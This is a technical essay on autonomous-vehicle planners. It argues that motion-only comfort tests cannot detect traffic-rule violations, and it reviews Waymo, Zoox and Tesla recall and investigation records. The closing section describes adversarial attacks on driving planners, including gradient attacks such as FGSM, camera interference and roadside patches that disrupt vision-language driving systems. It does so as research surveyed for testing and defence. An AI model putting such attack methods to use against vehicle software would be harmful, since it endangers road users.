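One argument for driving like a competent human is that legislators wrote traffic law for people and relied on them to fill the gaps. Cheng and colleagues point out that drivers coordinate through social cues and unwritten norms, and that a car following only the formal rules may struggle to negotiate busy traffic. Censi and colleagues say a car's specification has to cover, among other things, natural-looking behaviour and the local driving culture. Predictability also matters for safety. If most drivers roll slowly over a stop line, the driver behind may not expect a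 full three-second stop. Some benchmarks already make allowances for human driving. The second version of NAVSIM, for example, waives certain penalties where the recorded human would have incurred them too.

Part of the disagreement comes from incomplete formulas. If an officer waves a car through a red light, or the traffic code lets it cross a solid line to pass an obstruction, the car obeys the law as written when it proceeds. A checker that reports a violation in either case is missing an exception, which supporters of strict compliance can agree to add.

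The two sides differ over habits that the law does not excuse, such as speeding with the flow of traffic or rolling through a stop sign. The strict view seems stronger for priority and signals, because other people rely on these rules for their safety and competent drivers mostly follow them anyway. At the two junctions that Maierhofer and colleagues examined, almost everyone gave way when they should have. Speed and following distance are less clear-cut, because many drivers break those rules every day and none of these studies measured whether a car that always obeyed them would make the road around it safer.

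## Why tests of motion alone cannot detect rule violations

A kinematic test is any test that looks only at the motion itself and the vehicle's physical limits. Smoothness checks are one kind, and the feasibility test with the bicycle model is another. No test of this sort can decide whether a trajectory broke a traffic rule, and tightening its limits doesn't help. The argument has three premises:

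1. A kinematic test depends only on the trajectory and the vehicle.
2. Rule compliance depends on the scene too.
3. The same trajectory can be lawful in one scene and unlawful in another.

### The premises and what follows from them

Write K(τ, c) for the verdict of a kinematic test, where τ is the trajectory and c stands for the vehicle's constants, such as its wheelbase. Now turn the whole trajectory through an angle α and put it down somewhere else on the map. Each position p becomes Rp + m, where R is the rotation and m the shift, and each heading ψ becomes ψ + α. Speed comes from the distance |pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁|. The shift cancels in the subtraction and a rotation leaves lengths alone, so the speed is the same as before. The angle α cancels between successive headings in the same way. Acceleration, jerk, yaw rate and curvature all follow from speeds and heading changes, so for every such move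 g,

K(gτ, c) = K(τ, c)

If a planner writes its trajectory in map coordinates, a test can identify the street only by using a stored map, and it is then no longer kinematic. A feasibility test may also need to account for how slippery the road is, which is a fact about the scene. But wet asphalt only lowers the limit on lateral acceleration. That limit can't be used to infer the signal, because two equally wet junctions can have different signals.

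The second premise is the definition φ(τ, S) from the previous section, which makes compliance depend on the scene S as well as the trajectory τ. A few rules barely depend on the scene. In a country whose highest speed limit is 130 km/h, an ordinary car driving at 200 km/h is speeding on every public road, and a kinematic test can catch it. Most rules depend on the scene much more. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to obey traffic signs in simulation, then ran it again in 580 of the same scenes with each sign reduced to an unnamed object. Compliance fell from 90.3 to 28.9 percent. Pedestrian crossings were the one exception, because the road markings and waiting people indicated the rule. A test of motion alone has no information about the sign's meaning, the markings or the pedestrians.

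The third premise says that there is a trajectory τ and a pair of scenes S₁ and S₂ for which

φ(τ, S₁) = true and φ(τ, S₂) = false

If a kinematic test were always right, K(τ, c) would have to equal both φ(τ, S₁), which is true, and φ(τ, S₂), which is false. The test gives the same answer in both scenes, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

A stricter kinematic test rejects more trajectories, but any trajectory it still accepts would break a traffic rule in some location. A moving car breaks a rule if it runs a red light, and a stationary car breaks one if it is stopped on a level crossing. A kinematic test would therefore have to reject every trajectory to catch every violation.

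### A 3.5 m lane shift on two roads

Lane-change planners often use a fifth-degree polynomial for the sideways movement. *Hierarchical automatic lane-changing motion planning* (2021), for example, sets the lateral speed and acceleration to zero at both ends. *A Nonlinear Constrained Optimization Framework for Comfortable and Customizable Motion Planning* (2013) explains the choice: this curve has the smallest total squared jerk. For a shift of L metres in T seconds, with s = t/T, it is

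y = L · (10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

Differentiating twice and then once more gives

- lateral acceleration: (L/T²) · 60s(1 − s)(1 − 2s)
- lateral jerk: (L/T³) · 60(1 − 6s + 6s²)

The acceleration is greatest about a fifth of the way through, where the factor after L/T² reaches 5.77, and again in the opposite direction about a fifth before the end. The jerk is greatest at the start and the end, where its factor is 60. For a shift of 3.5 m in 4 s:

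- peak lateral acceleration = 5.77 × 3.5 / 16 = 1.26 m/s²
- peak jerk = 60 × 3.5 / 64 = 3.28 m/s³

nuPlan allows 4.89 m/s² and a combined jerk of 8.37 m/s³, so the curve uses about a quarter of one limit and two fifths of the other. At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) it is no tighter than a circle of 150 m radius, and the front wheels of a car with a 3 m wheelbase turn by about one degree.

The curve does exceed one published limit, the 3.0 m/s³ that Hajieghrary and colleagues set for lateral jerk. Stretching the shift from 4 to 4.2 s lowers the peak to 2.83 m/s³, which passes, but the car still ends up in the same lane.

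A car can follow this curve with the same accelerations, jerks and yaw rates on two roads where traffic keeps to the right and each lane is 3.5 m wide. On both roads, it starts in the middle of the right-hand lane and moves into the middle of the lane to its left. On the first road, the line between the lanes is dashed and the left lane is empty and runs in the same direction, so this is an ordinary lane change. On the second, the line is solid and the left lane is oncoming, so the car ends up facing the traffic. With a car 1.80 m wide, the lane margin there is 1.75 − 0.90 − 3.50 = −2.65 m.

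The timing of the lateral acceleration does not reveal the line crossing either. The acceleration first peaks after 0.85 s, when the car has moved 23 cm sideways and is still well inside its lane. The car's side reaches the line at about 1.4 s. At 2 s the car's centre is on the line, and the lateral acceleration is exactly zero.

Zhu and colleagues built a similar comparison from recorded scenes. They shifted route-following trajectories sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 m, kept the speeds the same and checked the lane directions against the map. This gave 42 pairs with identical comfort scores in which one of the two cars drove the wrong way, for 8.8 m on average. The result shows that such cases exist on real roads, which is enough to support the third premise. It doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers selected the pairs for their matching scores.

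A car that drives through a red light at a steady speed passes a motion test however low the test's limits are. Stopping lawfully from 50 km/h with the stop line 40 m ahead requires braking at 2.4 m/s² or more, so a test with a deceleration limit of 2 m/s² would reject the lawful stop and accept the violation.

### Do violations tend to be rough?

Most smooth lane changes are ordinary, lawful driving. Smoothness checks are still useful because they catch oscillating and physically impossible plans that a rule checker might pass.

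Rule violations may still tend to involve rough motion. A planner that handles an unfamiliar scene badly might produce a jagged plan that also crosses a line, and roughness would then be evidence of a violation. Only data on the plans that real planners produce can show whether violations do tend to be rough.

Even if rough plans are more likely to break traffic rules, roughness could be weak evidence of a violation. Suppose that 2 percent of plans break a rule, and that 30 percent of those are rough, compared with 10 percent of the plans that break no rule. A rough plan then has a nearly 6 percent chance of breaking a rule, and a smooth one has about a 1.6 percent chance. That difference would help an engineer choose which plans to inspect first, but a test that flags rough plans would miss 70 percent of violations, and most of the plans it flagged would break no rule.

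Some of the best evidence for the claim comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared planners before and after optimisation for a benchmark score. They measured heading jitter, which adds up how abruptly the planned heading changes, and a direction score that falls when the car drives against the traffic:

| Planner | Change in heading jitter (rad) | Change in direction score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
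| DiffusionDrive, version 1 to 2 | +1.37 | −0.013 |
| ReCogDrive, smaller model | +1.19 | −0.013 |
| ReCogDrive, larger model | +0.92 | −0.006 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.07 | −0.001 |
| GTRS-Dense | +0.02 | −0.004 |
| DrivoR with TOAD search | −0.14 | −0.004 |
| NoRD | −0.22 | +0.017 |

The three planners whose plans became much more jagged also drove the wrong way more, and NoRD improved on both measures. TOAD is the exception, because its plans became smoother but it drove the wrong way slightly more. These are averages for whole planners, so they don't show whether the jagged plans were the ones that went the wrong way. The controller also removes much of the jitter from the plan before NAVSIM tests comfort.

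Two papers found that more comfortable planners tend to score worse on Bench2Drive, but the way the benchmark measures comfort may explain this. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* found a correlation of −0.73 between comfort and driving score across twenty methods. *iPad* (2025) also found a negative correlation among 20 saved versions of its planner, and suggested that the benchmark's many hazards call for abrupt braking. *Comfortably Stuck* showed that the benchmark's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still, with a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. After correcting the score and comparing models at the same driving speed, it found no detectable relation between comfort and driving score, though eight models are too few to rule out a weak one. Driving score also combines rule violations with collisions and the share of the route completed, so these correlations can't isolate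 rule-breaking.

CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, appears in two of these studies. In *Comfortably Stuck*, it had the most comfortable ride for its speed of the eight models. In the tests by Smirnova and colleagues, it scored 2.9 percent for obeying the sign and reaching the destination, the lowest of all the planners. The low score isn't surprising, because CaRL received no information about the signs in those tests, but it shows that a planner can give a comfortable ride and still do very badly on a test of obeying signs.

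Motion tests also miss violations because of a selection effect. Planners that use comfort to help choose among candidate trajectories tend to discard the rough ones, whether or not they break traffic rules. The violations that remain are then mostly smooth, so a second comfort test will find few of them.

To settle the statistical claim, researchers would need plans from many planners, each with its raw motion values and a verdict from an independent rule checker. They would have to compare plans at similar speeds and in similar situations, because faster driving tends to be rougher whether or not it is lawful. They should then report the share of violations that a motion test catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms, which none of the studies above reports. They should report this share separately for each rule, since it may be quite different for red lights than for lane boundaries.

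### Comparing successive plans

A tester could also compare each plan with the one before it, as NAVSIM's Extended Comfort score does. This can catch sudden errors. Suppose one plan keeps to the lane at a steady speed and the next makes the 3.5 m shift. Over the same four seconds, the root-mean-square difference between their lateral accelerations is 0.91 m/s². Extended Comfort's limit is 0.7 m/s², so a comparison that included lateral acceleration would reject the pair.

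However, the comparison would reject the pair on both roads, because it detects the change of plan but has no information about the lane. If the planner includes the shift from the start, each new plan continues the same curve, and the comparison accepts it on both roads. It also accepts a car that approaches a red light at constant speed, as long as every plan continues through the light. The test is now K(τ₁, …, τₙ, c), which takes more trajectories as input but still doesn't include the scene.

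Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that inconsistent planning can occur with or without more wrong-way driving. After reinforcement learning, Qwen-Drive's Extended Comfort score on the original recorded scenes fell from 0.81 to 0.34, while its direction score stayed above 0.99. The smaller ReCogDrive model's Extended Comfort score fell similarly, from 0.76 to 0.33, but its direction score also dropped, from 0.98 to 0.96.

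Comparing successive plans can still reveal failures that no single plan shows. In one closed-loop experiment, 83 percent of the optimised Qwen-Drive's plans predicted that the car would slow down. Yet in 196 scenes, up from one before the optimisation, every new plan raised the speed that the previous plan had predicted for the same moment. In an example from the paper, the car keeps postponing its slowdown at a junction until it leaves the road.

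### Adding the map

A test can detect these violations if it is given a map, but it then becomes a rule checker and no longer tests motion alone. NAVSIM's direction score, for example, measures how far a car travels in oncoming lanes within any one second. A car gets full marks for less than 2 m, half marks for 2 to 6 m and zero beyond that. In the lane-shift example, the centre of the car crosses the line at 2 s and travels almost 14 m in the next second. The car therefore scores zero on the road with the oncoming lane and full marks on the other.

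Besides a map, the test needs the right rule. Outside junctions, NAVSIM's lane-keeping score fails a car that is more than 0.5 m from the centreline of its route for two seconds. If the route stays in the right-hand lane, even the lawful lane change fails, because the car is more than 0.5 m from that centreline after about 1.1 s.

Checking whether a car obeys a traffic light requires information that changes from moment to moment. The planner in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* learns to score speeds by the braking needed to stop at the line, v²/(2d), where d is the distance to it. A speed scores 1 if the car needs no more than 2.5 m/s², and the score falls to 0 at 4 m/s². A car approaching a red light at 13.9 m/s scores 1 at 60 m, about 0.5 at 30 m and 0 at 20 m, although its motion is the same in all three cases.

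Some researchers already report motion and location failures separately. *FeaXDrive* (2026), for instance, gives one rate for plans that bend too sharply and another for plans that leave the drivable area. This seems better than a single combined score, which doesn't show whether plans failed because of their motion or their location.

### Staying close to a human drive

Displacement error measures how far a planned trajectory is from the one a human drove in the same scene. If the human obeyed the rules and the plan matches the drive exactly, the plan obeys them too. But any difference between the two removes that guarantee, because the error doesn't show whether a line on the road lies between them.

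A car 1.80 m wide in the middle of a 3.50 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. A plan that runs 0.9 m to the left of a centred human drive therefore crosses the lane line, though its average error is only 0.9 m. A plan that follows the human's path 5 m further back has an error of 5 m but may break no rule. If the human stops 30 cm short of a stop line and the plan stops 30 cm past it, the final error is 60 cm.

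Even thresholds based on lane width can be too loose. *SAGE* (2026), which predicts paths through roadworks, counts a lane-level miss when the sideways error exceeds 1.83 m, half the width of a 12-foot lane. If the reference path is centred in the lane, the car's side reaches the line at an error of 0.93 m, and at 1.83 m half the car is in the next lane.

Smirnova and colleagues say that displacement-based tests make rule violations "unobservable by design". This is true of the displacement score, but a tester could also run a rule checker on the same plan. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no significant correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving score across seven planners (−0.36, p = 0.43). UniAD had the lowest error and the second-lowest driving score. Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relation,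 and *iPad* found that, among versions of one planner, those with lower error tended to drive better. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that planners with low error on ordinary inputs produced smooth trajectories that left their lanes when the inputs were altered.

Finally, the human driver may have broken a rule, as most of the drivers that Maierhofer and colleagues checked on German motorways did. A planner that copied those drives exactly would have zero displacement error and break the same rules.

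## How planners come to break rules smoothly in ordinary driving

A planner can break a traffic rule smoothly without anyone interfering with it. Its method of generating trajectories may exclude rough ones, so even a trajectory that breaks a rule is smooth. The planner may break the rule because its training included too few examples of it, its input lacks the sign that the rule depends on, it ranks two rules wrongly, or it has false information about the scene.

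Companies publish little about such failures. Most of the road evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, which publishes manufacturers' recall reports and some of its own investigation documents. The documents cited below describe where the cars went and sometimes why, but they don't record acceleration or jerk. The smoothness of the cars' motion is therefore inferred from descriptions, such as one of a car that stopped for a school bus and then drove on.

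### Planners that can hardly produce a rough path

Some planners choose a trajectory from a fixed list of several thousand, which engineers compile from recorded human driving. Because the entries come from real drives, they are feasible and nearly all of them are comfortable. The planner only chooses which entry to use, so a wrong choice still gives a smooth trajectory, but in the wrong place.

An entry that curves left with a radius of 400 m at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) has a lateral acceleration of 0.48 m/s², about a tenth of nuPlan's limit. After four seconds, the car is 3.9 m to the left of a straight path. It stays in its lane if the road bends the same way with the same radius, but on a straight road with lanes 3.5 m wide, it ends up in the next lane, which may carry oncoming traffic.

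A fixed list can also exclude the lawful response. Suppose the hardest stop in the list brakes at 4 m/s², and perception first detects a red light when the car is 20 m from the line. Stopping at the line would require braking at 4.8 m/s². The hardest stop in the list ends about 4 m past the line, so every entry breaks the rule.

Planners that fit polynomials have a similar limitation. A fifth-degree polynomial has six coefficients, so the position, speed and acceleration at the start and at the end determine it completely. The planner chooses only the end state and the duration T. If it puts the end point e metres too far to one side, the error adds e · (10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵) to the path, with s = t/T as before, and at most 5.77 · e/T² to the lateral acceleration. For an error of 1 m over 4 s, that is 0.36 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. The car in the earlier lane examples has 0.85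 m to spare on each side, so this error puts its side over the line.

An optimising planner can break a rule because breaking it is smoother. Suppose it minimises squared acceleration added up over time, plus a fixed penalty of 50 for running a red light. Stopping from speed v over a distance d with steady braking adds v³/(2d) to the total. From 13.9 m/s, that is 34 if the line is 40 m ahead and 67 if it is 20 m ahead. Driving through at constant speed adds only the penalty. The planner therefore stops if the line is more than 27 m ahead and otherwise drives through. If an engineer doubles the weight on comfort and leaves the penalty alone, this threshold rises to 54 m, where a lawful stop would require braking at only 1.8 m/s².

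Training can lead a neural network that outputs a single trajectory to produce smooth paths, even without a formula that enforces smoothness. Suppose a road widens before a junction into two lanes with a solid line between them. Half of the recorded drivers moved 1.75 m to the left and half moved 1.75 m to the right. The trajectory with the lowest average squared error goes straight ahead, along the solid line. The leftward and rightward accelerations cancel in the average, so this path is smoother than any the drivers took.

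The acceleration of an average trajectory is the average of the individual accelerations, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Planners that propose several candidate trajectories largely avoid averaging, but the controller still smooths the chosen trajectory, as it did with the jagged plans that Zhu and colleagues measured.

### Learning rules from examples

A planner trained by imitation learns a rule only if the recordings show drivers following it. Training minimises the average error over all recorded scenes, so a rule that matters in very few of them has little influence on what the planner learns. Suppose stopped school buses appear in one scene out of 10,000, and a planner drives past every one with a displacement error of 7 m. This raises its average error by 0.7 mm.

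Even large datasets may contain few examples of a rule that rarely applies. If a driver meets a stopped school bus once in 100 hours, nuPlan's 1,282 hours would contain about 13 examples. The network would have to learn from these to distinguish a bus with its stop arm out from one that has pulled over.

The network can also learn a shortcut that fits most of the examples. At red lights, drivers often stop behind a car that has already stopped. A network that has learned to stop behind stationary cars will do well on those recordings but fail when it is first at the line. Another shortcut is to rely on the car's own speed, as the nuScenes models did, since a moving car usually keeps moving. Both shortcuts lead the car to drive steadily through the junction.

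Some of the driving examples that planners learn from are also wrong. On 12 January 2026, six vehicles passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, while it was picking up children with its red lights flashing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). One was a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and the other five were passenger vehicles, presumably driven by people. A planner that learned from those five drives would have learned to pass the bus.

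Waymo has issued recalls over all three situations that Cheng and colleagues listed as hard to define: officers' gestures, roadworks and stopped school buses. The recalls are consistent with the idea that rare rules cause trouble, but they don't show that imitation is the cause, because rare situations are difficult for hand-written software too. Neither Waymo's school-bus recall report nor a similar report from its competitor Zoox lists imitation, or the form of the planner's output, as a cause.

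### Missing signs and signals

The argument against motion tests also applies to a planner whose input is incomplete. Let h(S) be the part of scene S that the planner receives. If two scenes differ only in a sign that h leaves out, then h(S₁) = h(S₂) and the planner outputs the same trajectory in both. It can obey the rules in both scenes only by always following the stricter requirement. If a 20 mph limit applies only during school hours, for example, the planner would have to keep to 20 mph past the school at all hours.

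A planner may lack information about a sign for several reasons. Engineers may have left signs out of the input format, as in the tests where CaRL received no information about them. The map may be older than the sign, or a lorry may hide it. Smirnova and colleagues showed how far compliance can fall without this information by replacing signs with unnamed objects. The planner won't brake for a sign it has no information about, so the resulting violation tends to be smooth. A car that holds 35 mph through an active 20 mph zone has a rule margin of −15 mph and no acceleration.

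According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a petitioner alleges that Tesla's Robotaxis, of which there are about 1,000, drive faster than the posted limit in active school zones. NHTSA received the petition, which included links to three videos, on 23 September 2026 and opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant it. The allegation is unproven. Even if it is true, the cars may have missed the sign, misread it, or detected it and driven too fast anyway.

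### Waymo's school-bus recall

Two rules can conflict, and a planner that ranks them wrongly will break the more important one. The best-documented case on the road is Waymo's recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. The cars had stopped or slowed for school buses, as the law requires, and then driven on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were out.

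Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its driving software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, which Waymo defines to include public buses and school buses. These features had been in the software for some time without causing the problem. The release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way.

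This happened only because the software both wrongly classified the waiting car as an obstruction and ranked clearing the way above staying stopped. Waymo's fix corrected the ranking, so the car no longer moves out of another vehicle's way when it should be waiting for a school bus. That seems more reliable than correcting the classification, because it still works if the classification is wrong again.

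A motion test would have flagged little. A car that pulls away from rest at 1 m/s² covers 12 m, roughly the length of a bus, in 4.9 seconds. The same movement would break no rule if the car made it a little later, after the school bus's stop arm had folded back.

A badly written rule checker could miss the violation too. The stop-sign formula described earlier requires only that the car stood still at some moment before it passed the line. A car that stops for a school bus and then drives past it satisfies a formula of that kind. The school-bus rule needs the form of the red-light rule, in which the car must wait until the signals end:

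G( (signals active ∧ short of the bus) ⇒ ( (short of the bus U signals off) ∨ G(short of the bus) ) )

The first known case was on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the case through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. Waymo knew of 12 citations for related events, all between 25 September and 14 November.

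NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency's letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), describes the incident. A driverless car came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped bus near children who were getting off, turned left around the bus and continued down the road.

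Waymo's engineers identified the fault that October. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company reported no collisions. Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

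### School-bus violations after the fix

The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That count included the 12 January incident in which five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The NTSB account of that morning describes a different failure from the one in the recall report. The Waymo car, with nobody inside, was travelling towards the bus on an undivided five-lane road and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, where people advise driverless cars from a distance. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

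Here a person gave the car the false information. Ranking the school-bus rule correctly can't prevent a violation if an assistant tells the car that the rule doesn't apply. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026, and one incident can't explain all the others.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that NHTSA will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the filing states that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo says it finished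 updating its cars.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses, had received no citations since March, and would answer NHTSA's questions (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. About 50 weeks then passed before the recall query, or 40 without the summer holidays. Even if weekly violations had fallen by three quarters after the fix, most of the total would still have come after it. So NHTSA's finding shows that the problem continued, but the fix may still have reduced violations.

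Waymo's reply isn't conclusive either. A citation requires someone to notice the violation and report it, and the 22 September event led to no citation. The period since March also includes the summer, when few school buses run.

The published counts are also hard to reconcile. Claims Journal gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, while the Austin district alone had reported 24 by January. Bot Mutiny found eight citations from the Austin district in NHTSA's summary, but the total there is confidential. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

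Turning these counts into rates requires the number of times each car encountered a stopped school bus, which NHTSA asked Waymo for in December 2025. The safety researcher Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues from the data he could find that Waymo's cars are far worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. He may be right, but a firm comparison would need the number of encounters for both. People break this rule too, as the five other vehicles in Austin show, but that count doesn't establish how often.

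### False information about the scene

A planner can follow every rule correctly and still break one if its information about the scene is wrong. Write Ŝ for the scene as the software represents it. The planner then produces a trajectory with

φ(τ, Ŝ) = true although φ(τ, S) = false

Such a violation is smoothest when the software's error persists. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 13.9 m/s and its software classifies the light as green all the way to the line. The car runs the light at constant speed, so its acceleration is zero and it would pass a comfort test. If the software instead corrects itself 20 m before the line, the car has to brake at 4.8 m/s² to stop in time, and it would fail the test because nuPlan's comfort limit is 4.05 m/s².

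Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 332 vehicles in December 2025 because its robotaxis had crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near junctions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) traces the case to 26 August 2025, when a robotaxi made too wide a right turn, partly crossed into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December Zoox had found 62 unnecessary crossings, or about four a week, none of which had led to a collision.

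Zoox names several causes, including "mislabeled double parked vehicles". It gives no details, but presumably the software mistook cars waiting in a queue for parked ones and steered around them. Crossing the line to pass a car that really is parked in the lane may be reasonable, so the error would be in the label rather than in the choice of manoeuvre.

Zoox also names causes other than perception errors. One is unexpected route changes, which may have left the car in the wrong place for its next turn. Another is "poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic", which sounds like a conflict between keeping the junction clear and staying in the lane. An update on 7 November fixed part of the problem, and another followed on 19 December.

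The word "unnecessarily" matters in this report because some line crossings are lawful, so Zoox could not count every crossing as a fault. Someone had to judge from the scene in each case whether the car had a good reason to leave its lane.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis that had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, as reported in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The incidents happened in April and May in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA warned in its notice that a car might enter a closed construction zone and "continue driving at speed". Of these documents, this warning comes closest to describing a smooth violation, because driving at a steady speed is normal on a freeway and is illegal here only because of the closure.

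Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to detect construction zones, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In a separate incident, a car tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly on the shoulder. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company soon withdrew from freeways nationwide.

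A new recall in November covered 4,488 vehicles. Its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The June remedy suggests that the software had trouble detecting closures. At the roadblock, the software may instead have detected the police vehicles but treated them as slow traffic.

**Waymo and police hand signals.** On the same day, Waymo issued a separate recall for the same number of vehicles because its cars had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled them to, as they had with school buses. The cars may have misread the gestures or given priority to another reason to move. The description of the fault fits either explanation.

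Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and it reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. A car that is good at avoiding other road users can drive through a closed lane without hitting anyone, so the violation will not appear in crash statistics.

### Tesla's red lights and opposing lanes

NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 in October 2025 into traffic violations by Tesla cars with Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles. Unlike the robotaxis, these cars have a driver who must supervise the system and remains responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries.

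Many of the reports concern red lights. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report about cars that failed to stop fully, failed to stay stopped or did not detect the signal correctly. In six other cases, the car drove into a junction against a red light and crashed, and four of those crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. The repeated failures at that junction suggest that something about it caused them, such as the position of its signals or an error in the map.

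The other main group concerns opposing lanes. Two crash reports, 18 complaints and two media reports describe cars that entered oncoming lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines while going straight, or tried to turn onto a road past wrong-way signs. Some of the reports overlap, so the counts can't be added together.

In some cases the lane change appeared to give the driver little notice or chance to intervene. Even a comfortable lane change can do this. In the 3.5 m shift calculated earlier, the car's side reaches the line after about 1.4 seconds, so a driver who needs a second to notice the drift and react has about 0.4 seconds left. A smooth drift is also harder to notice than an abrupt movement.

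By 3 December 2025, NHTSA's count had risen to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, according to its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The case was then still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and the letter describes the defect as alleged. It defines the defect to include violations at railway crossings.

Reports like these often can't show whether perception or planning failed, because either failure can produce the same motion. A car that stops at a red light and then drives on may have misread the signal, followed one meant for another lane, or read the signal correctly and moved off because of a planning error.

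NHTSA's letter to Tesla therefore asks for a timeline of every known crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. For each crash, Tesla must state which signals and lane markings the software registered, whether it registered them correctly, whether they conflicted with the map and what movement the car planned. These answers would distinguish a perception failure, in which the software registered a red light as green, from a planning failure, in which it registered the red light and still planned to cross. In the school-bus case, NHTSA's letter to Waymo asks for video that also shows each car's planned path, speed and acceleration. Those records would show how smoothly the cars moved as they passed the buses.

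## How adversarial inputs produce smooth violations

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately chosen to make the planner fail. As with the false information described above, the planner works from a scene Ŝ that differs from the real scene S. This difference arises by accident in ordinary driving, but an attacker searches for a small difference that does a lot of damage.

The attack changes the planner's inputs but not how it produces trajectories. A planner that chooses from a list of recorded human drives still chooses from that list under attack, so its output can stay smooth even when it is badly wrong.

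### What an attacker can change

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows and where the attacker acts. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most try inputs and observe the outputs. Of the 29 attacks on visual perception the survey lists, 20 are white-box. For driving, it also matters which part of the input the attacker changes.

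An attacker can alter data inside the vehicle, either the numbers that perception passes to the planner or the pixels of a camera image. This is the most precise kind of attack and the hardest to carry out, because it requires control of the car's software or of the link from the camera. An attacker with that much control might just send false steering commands, so these attacks are more useful as worst-case tests than as predictions of what criminals will do. Cruder attacks disturb the image from outside. *AD²* (2026) tests blur from sound waves that shake the camera and distortion from electromagnetic interference.

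An attacker can mislead the prediction software in a victim's car by driving another car near it along a particular path. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's car, but does need a model of the software to compute the path, and must then follow that path closely, probably with a computer steering.

**Objects and markings in the street.** Anyone can put up a poster or stick a patch on the road, but it is hard to design a pattern that works from many distances and angles and in changing light. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) found that patches on roadside advertising reliably disrupted three driving systems built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. The tests were run in the CARLA simulator, and trials with real displays are still to come.

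### Two gradient attacks

White-box attacks usually rely on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the planner's error changes as each input number changes. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights and reduce the error, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase it. A budget ε limits how much the attacker can change each input number.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step. If s is the input and L the error, the altered input is

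s̃ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛL)

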